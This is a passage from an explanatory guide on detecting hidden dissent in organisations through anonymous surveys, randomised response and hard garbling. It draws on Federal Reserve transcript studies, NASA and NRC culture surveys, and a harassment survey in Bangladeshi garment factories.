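The interval runs from about 6 points to about 30. If the company repeated the draw many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true gap. If names made no difference, a gap this large in either direction would appear in only about 1 in 200 draws. The company can be fairly confident that names are suppressing objections, but it cannot tell whether they suppress a few or many.

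With 400 people in each group and the same percentages, the interval would narrow to about 12 to 24 points. The original team of ten is too small for the test to be useful. If one of five people objected when named and two of five when anonymous, the gap would be 20 points, but the interval would extend more than 50 points either way.

Staff have to be assigned to the named or anonymous form at random. If they chose their own form, those with objections would tend to pick the anonymous one, and the two groups' results would differ even if nobody had changed an answer. Both groups should answer on the same day, before they can discuss their answers. Asking the same people twice, first with names and then without, is a poor substitute, because Deutsch and Gerard found that people tend to stand by an answer they have already written down. The company should also report how many people in each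 group did not return a form. If 30 people ignore the named version and only five ignore the anonymous one, some of the 30 may be objectors who preferred not to answer.

The named form must be what the company says it is, or the company is deceiving its staff. The company therefore has a duty to the 20 who objected under their own names, since it asked them to take a risk for the sake of a measurement. Senior managers should promise beforehand that nobody will suffer for an answer, even though a believable promise will make the gap smaller.

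If the two groups give the same answers, fear is a less likely explanation, but it is still possible because staff may doubt that the unmarked form is really anonymous. They may also sincerely agree, or they may tick "yes" on either form just to be done with it, because they don't care or expect the form to be ignored. A second question on both forms, such as "Would an objection from you change the decision?", would help identify people who see no point in objecting.

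### When the Federal Reserve's officials learned they had an audience

Few organisations randomise who has to give a name, but a similar change once happened by accident at the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates for the US central bank, the Federal Reserve. In the years economists have studied most closely, its chairman, Alan Greenspan, proposed a rate, the other officials gave their opinions, and then the 12 who had a vote that day voted. Staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, and the officials believed the staff then destroyed the tapes. In October 1993 Greenspan acknowledged that transcripts going back to 1976 still existed. The committee soon agreed to publish these and future transcripts with a five-year delay.

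Economists could therefore compare what Fed officials said when they thought the discussion was private with what they said when they knew the public would eventually read it. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, did this for 1989 to 1997. They found that after 1993, officials were less likely to disagree aloud with Greenspan's proposal, even after allowing for economic conditions and the Fed's own inflation forecasts. The Fed had already published votes before 1993, so if publishing the transcripts caused the change, voting should have stayed the same, and they found that it did.

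Official votes understated disagreement. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, compared them with the opinions officials voiced in meetings over the same years. In her corrected figures, voting members disagreed with Greenspan's interest-rate proposal in 11.8 per cent of their spoken opinions, but dissented in only 7.5 per cent of official votes. Among officials without a vote that day, 19.3 per cent disagreed aloud. Her original article had put these two rates of spoken disagreement at 28 and 34 per cent, before two other economists noticed an error. The corrected gap between spoken disagreement and official dissent is much smaller, but in the same direction.

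People who object aloud and then vote yes may have reasons other than fear. Meade suggests that some officials disagreed too slightly to vote no, or felt they should support a chairman who would have to defend the decision before Congress. The engineers' manager might likewise find that someone who argued for another week of tests and then voted to launch had decided the extra week wasn't worth arguing over any further.

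A larger study, *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026), supports the finding about the transcripts. It uses 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. Before the change, the Fed's governors, who work in Washington, disagreed with the chairman's policy 29 per cent of the time. Afterwards their rate of disagreement fell by about ten percentage points, while the rate among the presidents of the regional banks fell by about four.

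Neither study had a comparison group of officials unaffected by the change, and the economy was calmer in the late 1990s than in the 1970s. Statistical controls can only partly account for this, as Iaryczower and colleagues acknowledge. Some arguments may also have moved to private conversations before the meeting, so officials still heard one another's objections but the tape did not record them. Committee members were never anonymous, so the comparison shows what happened when officials who already spoke in front of colleagues and a powerful chairman also gained a public audience.

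The officials may have been right to think that open dissent would put them at a disadvantage. Howes, Dordal I Carreras and colleagues (2025), in *How the Fed Makes Decisions*, used transcripts from the period when members thought their meetings were private to work out which policy each participant wanted. After a member cast a dissenting vote, the committee's later decisions followed that member's preferences less closely, even after allowing for the arguments the member made. The study cannot easily show that the chairman or anyone else meant to punish dissenters.

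### Asking people what their colleagues think

Comparing named with anonymous answers shows whether people hide their views, but not whether they know that others share them. To find that out, the manager can ask people in an anonymous survey what they think and what they believe their colleagues privately think.

Suppose the manager asks each of her ten engineers whether they want to wait, and how many of the other nine they think do. Six want to wait. If everyone guessed correctly, those six would answer "five" and the four supporters would answer "six", for an average of 5.4. If the average is 2, the team is in pluralistic ignorance. One engineer's wrong guess would mean little. But if the guesses were just careless, some would probably be too high and others too low, and here nearly all are too low.

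The best-known use of this measure is a set of four studies of drinking at Princeton University, published in 1993. The psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked students how comfortable they were with campus drinking practices and how comfortable they thought the average student was. In every study, students thought they were less comfortable than the average student. Some of them must have been right, but a representative group of students cannot, on average, be less comfortable than the average student. Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, add that students believed their peers were uniformly at ease, so a student with misgivings would have thought she was nearly alone.

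Students misjudged their friends in the same way, so knowing people well did not correct the mistake. Prentice and Miller also followed students over a semester and found that the men's own attitudes moved towards the norm they had imagined, while the women's did not. This is some evidence for Kuran's idea that people can come to hold a view they at first only attributed to others, although the study covered only a few months and the effect appeared only in men.

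Such a gap can have causes other than pretence. Students may have told researchers they were less comfortable than they were, in order to seem responsible. They may also have generalised from the loudest drinkers. *Students overestimate alcohol abuse*, from Hobart and William Smith Colleges, quotes a researcher who gave that second explanation for a survey of more than 75,000 students at 130 colleges, most of whom thought their fellow students drank more than they did. In an office, the most enthusiastic supporters of a launch may talk about it most, and their colleagues could overestimate support even if nobody lied. Economists have found similar errors outside universities, for instance among Saudi men who underestimated other men's support for women working outside the home.

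The question should ask what colleagues privately think. "How many of your colleagues would object?" could mean object in a meeting, and an engineer who answers "none" may be correct. The company should also look at the actual split before it uses the term pluralistic ignorance. If 38 of 100 staff want to wait and their colleagues guess 15, staff are underestimating the dissent, but most of them do support the launch.

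The gap can also run the other way, with staff describing themselves as content and their colleagues as worried. In that case, they may not trust the survey and may be using the question about colleagues to report their own worry.

### Is the anonymous answer the true one?

A sceptical manager might accept that 38 engineers objected anonymously and only 20 under their names, but still consider the named count more accurate. The manager could argue that people think more carefully when they sign their answers, because they may have to defend them. An anonymous engineer who is angry about her bonus can vote to stop the launch out of spite, and another may enjoy sounding tougher than he is.

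The objection is right that the comparison cannot show by itself which answers are closer to what people think. It shows only that being identifiable changes the answers. People who answer anonymously risk much less by speaking, but they also don't have to justify their answers.

A study of the Fed by Iaryczower and colleagues gives the sceptic some support. They built a mathematical model of how officials choose a recommendation, fitted it to the record, and used it to estimate how often recommendations would have been right with and without publication. Publication made officials disagree less, yet in the model it also made them right more often overall. Officials who knew that the public would read their words tended to set aside their personal leanings towards high or low rates, because they wanted to look competent and unbiased. Recommendations were right more often under secrecy in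 booms and under publication in recessions. These results depend on the model's assumptions, including that every official either always knows the state of the economy or wants to appear to. Still, they are a reason to separate the question of what staff privately want from the question of what the organisation should do.

The company can test for venting by adding a question to both forms that is unrelated to the launch, such as whether the office should change its opening hours. If anonymous staff are 18 points more negative about that too, the gap over the launch probably reflects general grumbling. If they are only 3 points more negative about the opening hours, the other 15 points need another explanation, and fear is a good candidate. The company can also ask what people would give up, such as whether they would still want to wait if it delayed everyone's bonus by a month. Someone who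 only wants to annoy the manager is less likely to say yes. Researchers have separately tested whether anonymity makes answers more accurate in general.

Motives matter much less when staff report facts the manager can check. If a dozen anonymous forms mention that the second test failed, the manager can open the test log.

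## Running an anonymous staff survey

A manager of ten engineers can hand out identical slips and leave a box by the door. In a company of 1,000, someone has to decide who collects the answers, who receives a form, how to keep outsiders from answering, what to ask and what to publish. Some of these decisions are hard to reverse, because the company can't take back a table of results that a manager has already read.

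### Who runs the survey and who takes part

An engineer who fears her manager will answer a survey cautiously if the manager collects the forms. She will be almost as cautious if they go to a personnel department that also handles promotions and dismissals. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, keeps its managers at some distance from the answers. Its internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, hired the consultancy Willis Towers Watson to survey staff in late 2015.

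An outside firm protects staff only if its contract requires it to give the employer totals and never individual answers. A firm that is hired both to survey staff about their culture and to change that culture also earns more if it finds a culture that needs changing. According to CBS News, the US space agency NASA hired a company in 2004 to plan and run a change in its culture, and the same company surveyed staff about that culture.

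That survey went only to NASA's own employees, so it missed contract workers. The engineers' company would make a similar mistake if it left out agency technicians, who may be the first to see a fault and the easiest to dismiss. People who resigned recently are worth asking too, though the company should count their answers separately because some will have left angry.

### Keeping out repeat and outside answers

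If the company emails everyone the same open link, anyone who obtains it, including a former employee or a competitor, can answer as often as they like. Suppose 400 staff answer and 280 of them say they are worried about safety. If 20 of those 280 each send five extra forms, the count becomes 380 out of 500, and the share rises from 70 to 76 per cent.

Checking that respondents belong to the organisation usually makes them easier to trace. *Impact of different privacy conditions and incentives on survey response rate* (Murdoch, Simon and colleagues, 2014) compared the first three methods in this table. The fourth is another simple option for an office.

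| Method | Who could link an answer to a name? | Can someone answer twice? | Can the organiser tell whom to remind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A code on each form | Anyone with the list of codes | No | Yes |
| A numbered envelope that the organiser separates from the form on arrival | The organiser, until the two are apart | No, because the organiser discards the second | Yes |
| An unmarked envelope, and a coded postcard sent separately | Nobody | Yes, without the organiser noticing | Mostly, though some people return only one of the two |
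| Single-use codes that staff draw from a box | Nobody, if no one records who drew which | Only with a colleague's code | No |

Numbering the return envelopes can discourage staff from taking part in a survey. *Effect of numbering of return envelopes on participation, explicit refusals, and bias* (Perneger, Cullati and colleagues, 2014) reports on a survey that asked doctors and nurses in Geneva about things they regretted in caring for patients. The researchers first used numbered envelopes, and an unusual number of people returned the form with a box ticked to decline. Two months later, they wrote to a second random batch of staff and left the numbers off. Completed forms rose from 30 to 35 per cent of eligible staff, and explicit refusals fell from 23 to 17.5 per cent.

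The rise in completed forms could have been due to chance. But when Perneger and colleagues pooled this result with six earlier experiments, numbering the questionnaires lowered the response rate by 2.4 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 4.4), or about 24 fewer forms in a company of 1,000. They found no sign that the effect was larger for sensitive topics, though seven experiments are too few to rule that out. *Numbering questionnaires had no impact on the response rate* (Kundig, 2011), one of the earlier experiments, surveyed hospital staff about patient safety and found that numbering only slightly influenced their answers.

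Online log-ins may do equally little harm. In *Effects of Personalized Versus Generic Implementation of an Intra-Organizational Online Survey*, Mueller, Straatmann and colleagues (2014) sent a personal invitation and password to some of 815 employees, and a general invitation to the rest. The two groups felt about equally anonymous, answered at similar rates and gave similar answers. It is therefore probably safe for a company with ordinary levels of trust to check that respondents are employees. Where staff have recently seen a colleague punished for speaking up, drawing codes from a box is safer.

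### Wording the questions

"How worried are you about management's reckless launch date?" reveals the writer's opinion, and someone who is content with the date has to dispute the wording before answering. "Does our world-class safety process give you confidence in the launch?" is biased in favour of the launch. A fairer question would be "On the evidence you have seen, should the launch go ahead on 1 March, go ahead later, or not go ahead?", with "I don't know enough to say" as another option. Without that option, people in finance will guess, and the company will count their guesses alongside the judgement of the people who ran the tests.

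A question such as "Is communication good here?" is neutral enough but gives the manager nothing to investigate. She would learn more by asking whether people had a safety concern in the past year that they did not raise with anyone above them, and what happened to the last concern they did raise. Before sending the survey, she can show the draft to one person who favours the launch and one who opposes it, and revise it if either can tell which side wrote it.

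People can answer strategically even when a question is well worded. Suppose the manager asks her ten engineers how many weeks of delay they want and plans to use the average. Their honest answers are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4, which average 1.6 weeks. If one of the engineers who wants four weeks writes 40, the average rises to 5.2. The median, the midpoint of the answers in order, stays at 1.5 because that engineer's honest answer was already well above it. If the manager says in advance that she will use the median, most people will gain nothing by exaggerating.

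Announcing that the launch will be delayed if half the staff object turns the survey into a vote, which gives staff a reason to exaggerate their concerns. Staff may also give more favourable answers than they believe, for instance to protect a well-liked boss whose bonus depends on the score. Asking which test result worries people gives some protection against both, since anyone who exaggerates has to invent a fault that the manager can check.

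### Background details and small groups

Employers like to break results down by department, site, grade, sex and years of service. Five departments, three sites, three grades, two sexes and four bands of service make 360 combinations, so a company of 1,000 would have an average of fewer than three people in each. Many employees would be the only person with their combination. The company should therefore collect a detail only if the answer would affect what it does, and it should use broad bands. Murdoch and colleagues recorded age only as under 50 or 50 and over for this reason.

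Most survey firms also set a minimum group size and hide results for any smaller group. Truecolorsintl, a firm that sells staff surveys, advises a minimum of five, and a higher one for sensitive topics. If two people objected to something, their manager could easily guess who they were in a team of three, but would find it much harder in a team of 20.

A minimum group size doesn't stop readers from working out one person's answer by subtracting one group's results from another's, which statisticians call differencing. Suppose the company reports that 10 of the 40 people in a department object to the launch. Another page covers everyone in that department with at least a year's service, and shows 9 objectors out of 39. Both groups are far above any usual minimum, but readers can tell that the department's one newcomer objected. If the second page had shown 10 objectors, they could tell that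 she didn't.

Percentages give the same result, because only 10 objectors out of 40 make 25 per cent and only 9 out of 39 round to 23. Rounding to the nearest ten per cent doesn't hide the newcomer's answer here either. The 25 per cent becomes 30, which means at least 10 of the 40 objected, and the 23 per cent becomes 20, which means at most 9 of the 39 did, so the newcomer must still be the tenth objector.

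Hiding a small group can fail in a similar way if the company also prints a total. Imagine a division of 50 people in three teams:

| Team | Staff | Objectors |
|---|---|---|
| A | 22 | 6 |
| B | 24 | 6 |
| C | 4 | Hidden |
| Whole division | 50 | 15 |

Anyone can work out that three of the four people in team C objected. To protect them, the company has to hide team B's result as well. Readers could then work out only that 9 of the 28 people in teams B and C objected.

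The minimum therefore has to apply to every group whose results a reader could work out by adding or subtracting published figures. Truecolorsintl recommends comparing each planned breakdown with all the others before publishing. This is practical for a short, fixed list of tables, but close to impossible when managers choose their own filters on an online dashboard, or when the company repeats the survey every month and one person leaves between surveys. In those cases the company can publish fewer breakdowns or add small random errors to the counts.

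Response figures can also reveal how many people in a small office did not answer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *1st Level Subagency Comparison Report* (2016) lists an office that returned six surveys, a response rate of 75 per cent, so the head of that office could tell that two of the eight recipients had not answered. Written comments are another risk because people describe events that only they witnessed. Truecolorsintl suggests summarising comments by theme instead of printing them, although a safety team may need the details that a summary leaves out.

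### What to promise

*Electronic Questionnaires Design and Implementation*, a guide for researchers, recommends telling respondents that nobody will store their email address with their answers and that the analysis will use only group totals. If the organiser could still trace someone, the organiser should call the survey "confidential" rather than "anonymous". Staff also need to know who will see the individual forms, when the organiser will destroy them, the smallest group that will appear in the results, and the date everyone will see those results.

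Management can promise to answer each main finding by a fixed date, but it can't honestly promise to do whatever the majority wants. It should also say whether it will use the scores to judge individual managers, since that would affect how some people answer. The first page should tell staff where else to report an urgent hazard, because the survey forms may sit unread for weeks.

### Does anonymity make answers more accurate?

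To test whether anonymity makes people answer more honestly, researchers need to know the truth from another source. Ong and Weiss (2000), in *The impact of anonymity on responses to sensitive questions*, gave a questionnaire to 155 undergraduates and had independent information on whether 79 of them had cheated. Among the cheaters, 25 per cent admitted it when the survey was confidential and 74 per cent when it was anonymous. Telling students that cheating was common, or that it was rare, made no difference.

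Suppose 30 per cent of a company's staff have signed off a test they never ran. If they admitted it at the same rates as the students in Ong and Weiss admitted cheating, a confidential survey would put the figure at 7.5 per cent and an anonymous one at about 22 per cent. The anonymous figure is much closer to the truth but still too low, because some people hold back even when nobody could trace them. This is one reason researchers developed randomised response and list experiments. The percentages from Ong and Weiss cover only students who had cheated, so they don't show whether anonymity leads innocent people to claim things they never did.

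In three studies with college students, Lelkes and colleagues (2012) found that complete anonymity sometimes led students to admit more unflattering things, but consistently made their reports less accurate. The students also took less care over the questions. Lelkes and colleagues attribute this to a loss of accountability, which fits the sceptical manager's argument that people think harder about answers they sign.

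The two findings are compatible because fear and carelessness affect different questions. Someone who cheated remembers it and only has to decide whether to admit it. An engineer estimating how many hours she spent on safety reviews last quarter has little to hide, but the answer takes effort to work out. Anonymity should therefore help most with questions that are easy to answer but risky to answer honestly, such as "Have you kept a safety concern from your manager?" For questions that take effort and carry little risk, the company would do better to check its records or ask people by name.

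Anonymity also affects who answers. Murdoch and colleagues wrote to 324 men who had served at the time of the 1991 Gulf War and had applied to the US Department of Veterans Affairs for post-traumatic stress benefits. They randomly assigned each man a coded form, a numbered envelope or a separate postcard, in increasing order of privacy. If privacy only made people more honest, painful disclosures should have become more common at each step.

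| | Coded form | Numbered envelope | Separate postcard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned the survey | 56.0% | 63.3% | 62.3% |
| Reported sexual abuse | 14.8% | 33.3% | 13.6% |
| Reported physical abuse in childhood | 57.4% | 59.4% | 75.8% |
| Reported combat | 90.2% | 72.1% | 74.5% |
| Had used the department's mental health care in the past year, according to its records | 54.1% | 65.2% | 33.3% |

No such pattern appeared. The final row comes from official records, so honesty can't explain its differences. Different kinds of men seem to have returned the three versions, and Murdoch and colleagues suggest that this may explain some of the differences in what the men disclosed. Each group returned fewer than 70 forms, and the differences for childhood abuse and combat could be due to chance. Still, an employer that compares named with anonymous forms should check whether both versions drew answers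 from the same departments and grades.

Switching a survey from paper to a screen makes little difference. *Social desirability is the same in offline, online, and paper surveys*, a meta-analysis of 51 studies with 16,700 participants, found almost no difference in how favourably people presented themselves in each format. There is some evidence, though, that people admit more on a computer when asked about highly sensitive behaviour.

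### When most staff do not answer

Suppose a company sends a survey to its 1,000 staff. Four hundred answer, and 280 of them are worried about safety. Reporting that 70 per cent of staff are worried would be a guess, because nobody knows what the other 600 think. The share among all staff could be anywhere from 28 per cent, if none of those 600 is worried, to 88 per cent, if all of them are.

In general, if a share r of staff respond and a share w of those are worried, the true share lies between:

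- lowest: r × w = 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28
- highest: r × w + (1 − r) = 0.28 + 0.6 = 0.88

The width of this range is 1 − r, the share who did not answer, so inviting more people doesn't narrow it. A survey of 100,000 people with a 40 per cent response rate would leave the same 60 percentage points of uncertainty.

The company can narrow the range by making assumptions it is willing to defend. It might argue that worried people had more reason to answer, so the 600 who didn't answer are no more likely to be worried than the 400 who did. That lowers the top of the range to 70 per cent. If it also assumes that the silent staff are at least half as likely to be worried as those who answered, the bottom rises to 49 per cent (0.28 + 0.6 × 0.35). But the first assumption is doubtful where people are afraid, because the most worried may also be the least willing to fill in the form.

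Another method is to correct for differences in response rates between departments. Suppose 240 of the 400 staff in engineering answered, and 192 of those 240 (80 per cent) are worried. In the other departments, 160 of the 600 staff answered, and 88 of those 160 (55 per cent) are worried. Weighting each group by its share of all staff gives an estimate of 65 per cent (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.55). This corrects for the higher response rate in engineering, but not for any difference within engineering between the people who answered and those who didn't.

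Murdoch and colleagues found a way to compare men who replied with men who did not, without identifying anyone. They printed a short code on each form for a few broad facts, such as the man's age band and branch of service, that many other men shared. When a man's postcard arrived, the computer deleted his entry from the list, eventually leaving only the entries of men who had not replied. An employer could do the same, but its codes would have to be very broad, and it should tell staff what they mean. Murdoch and colleagues disguised their codes as part of a return address. An employee who found a hidden code on an "anonymous" form would have good reason to distrust the next one.

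The best remedy is to collect some of the missing answers. The postcard method shows who has not replied, so the company can pick 60 of the 600 at random and have someone they trust approach each of them. Suppose 50 of the 60 then fill in an anonymous form and 15 of those are worried. Ten are still silent, so between 15 and 25 of the 60 are worried. Scaled up to all 600, that is between 150 and 250 people. Adding the original 280 puts the worried share of the whole company between 43 and 53 per cent. Sampling error adds six or seven points at either end, which widens the range to about 37 to 60 per cent. The follow-up has still narrowed the range from 60 points to 23, without any guess about the people who stayed silent.

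Paying people can also raise response rates. In the veterans' study, 68 per cent of the men offered $20 replied, compared with 53 per cent of those offered $10. The larger payment also drew in younger men and more men with jobs, which changed the mix of respondents.

A low response rate does not always make a survey misleading. *Demographic differences between health care workers who did or did not respond* (Listyowardojo, Nap and Johnson, 2011) notes that bias can arise when the people who don't answer differ from those who do in a way likely to affect the conclusions. Perneger and colleagues cite a survey of hospital patients in which the results at 30 per cent response hardly differed from those at 70 per cent. But those patients had no boss who might read their answers. When a company asks staff whether they are afraid to speak up, that fear may be what keeps some of them from answering.

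### NASA after the Columbia accident

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry, killing its seven astronauts. Accident investigators blamed NASA's management as much as the foam that had damaged the wing at launch. NASA then hired the consultancy Behavioral Science Technology (BST), which surveyed all NASA employees in February 2004 and also held interviews and focus groups. The trade magazine ISHN reported that 45.2 per cent of employees responded, about the same as in earlier NASA surveys.

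The lowest scores were for "upward communication" and for how far employees felt the organisation supported them. NASA (2004) reported that teamwork and communication were strong within work groups, that upward communication about safety needed to improve, and that results varied little between sites. Government Executive's *Earth to Managers* (2004) put the main finding more bluntly, saying that workers were still afraid to speak up about safety more than a year after the accident.

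With a 45.2 per cent response rate, any percentage from the survey could be far from the figure for all employees. If 60 per cent of respondents had given a particular answer, the true share could be anywhere from 27 to 82 per cent. BST's *Assessment and Plan for Organizational Culture Change at NASA* (2004) includes an appendix of response bias tests to address this problem. The survey also combined several questions into one score for "Upward communication". Even with a higher response rate, managers could not have told from a low score which meeting or decision had kept a concern from reaching them.

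BST proposed coaching for all employees, starting with NASA's head, Sean O'Keefe, according to the news site SpaceRef. A senior official, James Jennings, also warned middle managers: "If we can't change the people, we'll change out the people." The warning showed staff that NASA's leaders took the findings seriously, but it gave every middle manager a reason to want better scores next time, whether or not anyone felt safer.

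NASA surveyed its culture again in 2007. NASA Watch's *NASA Culture Survey* quotes the agency's conclusion, from January 2008, that it could expect more of itself on open communication and organisational support. These were much the same weak points as in the first survey, in 2004. Both may have improved since then, but NASA's senior managers were still not satisfied with either.

### Repeated surveys at the nuclear regulator

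The NRC has surveyed its staff many times. Towers Watson (2012) surveyed all 3,755 employees for the Inspector General, and 70 per cent of staff answered the next survey in 2015. Repeating the same questions should reveal a trend, but the Inspector General cautioned that the NRC had been growing quickly in 2009 and had since changed its leaders and reorganised its offices. A lower score in 2015 might therefore reflect anxiety about the reorganisation.

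In *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised the NRC, drew on several staff surveys. The share of staff who said that fear of reprisal would stop them disclosing a suspected violation of the law rose every year from 2010 to 2015, when it reached 13 per cent. Only 15 per cent would have been willing to raise a safety concern through the Differing Professional Opinion programme, the NRC's formal route for dissent. 53 per cent said their co-workers would not use a second route, in which staff refuse to agree to a document.

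These figures don't all measure fear. The 85 per cent may include people who would happily take a concern to their boss but don't want to start a formal procedure. The 53 per cent figure measures what people believe about their colleagues, and they could be wrong, as in pluralistic ignorance. The 13 per cent is the most direct measure of fear, but it covers only people who answered. If about 62 per cent responded, as in 2016, the share among all staff could be anywhere from 8 to 46 per cent.

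The NRC followed up its 2009 survey with focus groups. The Union of Concerned Scientists obtained the results through a freedom of information request and described them in *NRC and Safety Culture*. In January 2018 the NRC circulated a 100-page internal study of reprisals, written by Renee Pedersen, who had run its dissent programmes for years. In *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, Lochbaum (2018) took the study as confirmation that staff were afraid to speak. The dissent process was still under discussion in June 2025, when the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) held a workshop on the agency's culture with former commissioners, senior leaders and staff, and devoted part of one session to improving the process.

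## Survey questions that protect each answer

An employee who fears reprisal for reporting a violation may also doubt that a survey about it is anonymous. She can't inspect the server that stores her answers, and if the personnel department gave the survey firm her email address, she knows that somebody has a list of names. Even a sincere employer may have no way to prove to her that the survey is anonymous.

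A survey can protect respondents by letting chance alter some of their answers, so an employer who reads an engineer's answer next to her name still can't tell what she thinks. With enough answers, the company can correct the total for these random changes and estimate how many people hold the view.

### Randomised response

Warner, in *Randomized Response* (1965), proposed the original version of this idea. Suppose a company wants to know how many of its 200 engineers would like to postpone a launch. It gives each of them a spinner that lands on statement A three times in four and on statement B one time in four:

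- A: "I want to postpone the launch."
- B: "I do not want to postpone the launch."

The engineer spins in private to select a statement. She answers "yes" if the statement is true of her and "no" if it isn't, and never reveals which statement came up.

Suppose 80 of the 200 want to postpone. About 60 of them will land on A and answer "yes". Of the other 120, about 30 will land on B and also answer "yes". The company sees 90 "yes" answers, or 45 per cent, and works backwards. If π is the true share, p the chance of landing on A and λ the share who answer "yes", then:

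λ = πp + (1 − π)(1 − p)

π = (λ + p − 1) / (2p − 1) = (0.45 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.5 = 0.40

The standard error is:

√(λ(1 − λ)/n) / (2p − 1) = √(0.45 × 0.55/200) / 0.5 = 0.07

The 95% interval runs from about 26 to 54 per cent. A direct question that everyone answered honestly would give about 33 to 47 per cent, so the spinner doubles the width. Warner calculated that if half the population holds the view, a survey with this spinner needs about 400 people to match the precision of 100 direct answers. Both intervals apply if the 200 are a sample from a larger workforce. If they are the company's entire engineering staff, the spinner alone still leaves an error of about 12 points either way.

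The protection is only partial. Of the 90 engineers who answered "yes", 60 want to postpone, so a manager who sees an engineer's "yes" can raise his estimate of the chance that she wants to postpone from 40 to 67 per cent. A spinner closer to an even split would protect her better, but at exactly 50/50 the answers would contain no information.

Randomised response also asks some people to give an answer they would rather not give. An engineer who supports the launch and lands on B is supposed to answer "yes", the same answer most doubters are giving. She may say "no" to be safe. Suppose a quarter of each group (20 doubters and 30 supporters) answer "no" whatever the spinner shows. The number of "yes" answers falls to about 68, and the estimate falls from 40 per cent to about 18. If the same 20 doubters had lied when asked directly, the company would have counted 60 people who wanted to postpone,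 or 30 per cent. So when people ignore the spinner, the protected question can give a less accurate estimate than a direct one.

The company can sometimes detect this. If everyone follows the instructions, at least a quarter of the answers should be "yes", give or take a few points, even if nobody wants to postpone. A result of 15 per cent would put the estimated share who want to postpone at minus 20 per cent, which means people are ignoring the spinner or have misunderstood it.

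Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, cite research by Chuang and colleagues in which respondents often broke the rules and gave the least sensitive answer. They also cite work by Rosenfeld and colleagues in which randomised response did better than direct questions in a large one-off survey. Rule-breaking is a greater risk when an employer surveys the same staff every year. Once frightened supporters stop giving the "yes" that the spinner requires, nearly every "yes" comes from somebody who means it. A "yes" then incriminates whoever gives it, so the doubters stop giving it too.

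### Letting the software alter the record

Hard garbling avoids this problem by taking the spinner away from the respondent. Each engineer answers a plain question, "Do you want to postpone the launch?" The survey software keeps every "yes" but changes a fixed share of the "no" answers to "yes". Nobody has to say anything untrue, and anyone recorded as a "yes" can say the software may have put it there.

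Suppose 40 of the 200 engineers answer "yes" and 160 answer "no". If the software changes a fifth of the "no" answers, it turns 32 of them into "yes", and the record shows 72, or 36 per cent. With g as the share changed, the company recovers the original figure:

true share = (observed − g) / (1 − g) = (0.36 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.20

Here 40 of the 72 recorded "yes" answers are genuine. If only four engineers had objected, there would be about 43 recorded "yes" answers, and about one in eleven would be genuine. Hard garbling therefore best protects people with rare complaints, whom a manager could otherwise single out most easily.

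*Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2019) compares the methods in theory and in the laboratory. In theory, randomised response ends up working no better than a direct question when respondents are frightened and think strategically. Hard garbling keeps working because the software still produces "yes" answers even if every respondent says "no". In the laboratory, hard garbling brought out more information than direct questions, but randomised response worked much better than predicted. In further experiments, participants who could learn from other people's results moved towards the predicted behaviour. Chassang and Zehnder concluded that organisations cannot rely on randomised response for regular use. They also found that false accusations caused a small but persistent error in their estimates of how much each method helped.

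An engineer can see for herself that a spinner is random, but with hard garbling she has to trust that the software does what the survey firm claims. The firm could in principle keep her original answer. Boudreau and colleagues think an outside body that works with the same staff for years can earn that trust, but that randomised response may be better for a one-off survey by strangers. Garbling also puts engineers who answered "no" at risk, because some of them will appear to have complained if the record leaks.

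The software can decide at random, separately for each record, whether to make it read "yes" regardless of the engineer's answer, or it can choose exactly 40 of the 200 records in advance to treat this way. In this example, fixing the number reduces the typical error that garbling adds from about 3 points to about 1.4, but gives slightly less protection if the file leaks. Boudreau and colleagues therefore suggest separate draws where leaks are a particular danger.

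Repeating the survey can undo the protection. Suppose the company keeps each engineer's record and asks the same garbled question every month. After a year, an engineer who objected each time has twelve "yes" answers, while one who never objected almost certainly has several "no" answers. The survey firm should either discard the link between one month's records and the next, or use the same set of altered records every time. Randomised response has the same weakness if each person spins again for every survey.

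### The experiment in Bangladeshi garment factories

Boudreau and colleagues ran the first test of hard garbling outside a laboratory. They worked with a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh that had more than 25,000 workers and whose senior managers wanted to know how supervisors were treating staff. The researchers surveyed workers at two of its plants, where 93 per cent of the managers were men. Female interviewers from a research institute at BRAC University phoned workers outside working hours, at times when they could talk in private.

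The interviewers tried to recruit 3,578 workers and surveyed 2,245, or 63 per cent. Most of the rest never answered the phone, probably because the company's list of numbers was out of date. About four fifths of those surveyed were women.

Each worker heard examples of threatening behaviour, then of physical harassment, then of sexual harassment. After each set, the interviewer asked whether the worker's line supervisor had done any of those things to them against their will in the past year. Workers answered only "yes" or "no" and did not have to say which action they meant.

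The researchers randomly assigned workers to nine versions of the survey, which combined three changes. In some versions, the software turned a fifth of the "no" answers into "yes", and the interviewer explained this beforehand. In some, the interviewer first built rapport by chatting about family and hobbies, following a short or a long script. In some, she did not ask which production team the worker was on or who their supervisor was. The table shows how many workers took each version.

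| | No rapport-building | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question, team recorded | 412 | 190 | 188 |
| Direct question, team not recorded | 197 | 189 | not tried |
| Hard garbling, team recorded | 416 | 188 | 195 |
| Hard garbling, team not recorded | not tried | 270 | not tried |

One interviewer had not followed the procedure for entering garbled answers, so the researchers dropped all her surveys. They also dropped one worker who was under 18, which left 2,143 workers. The next table gives the share who reported harassment in the most basic version, followed by how many percentage points each change added or removed.

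| | Threats | Physical harassment | Sexual harassment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question, no rapport-building, team recorded | 9.9% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Effect of hard garbling | +4.5 | +4.4 | +4.8 |
| Effect of building rapport | +1.1 | −0.9 | +1.9 |
| Effect of not recording the team | +1.0 | +2.8 | +0.5 |

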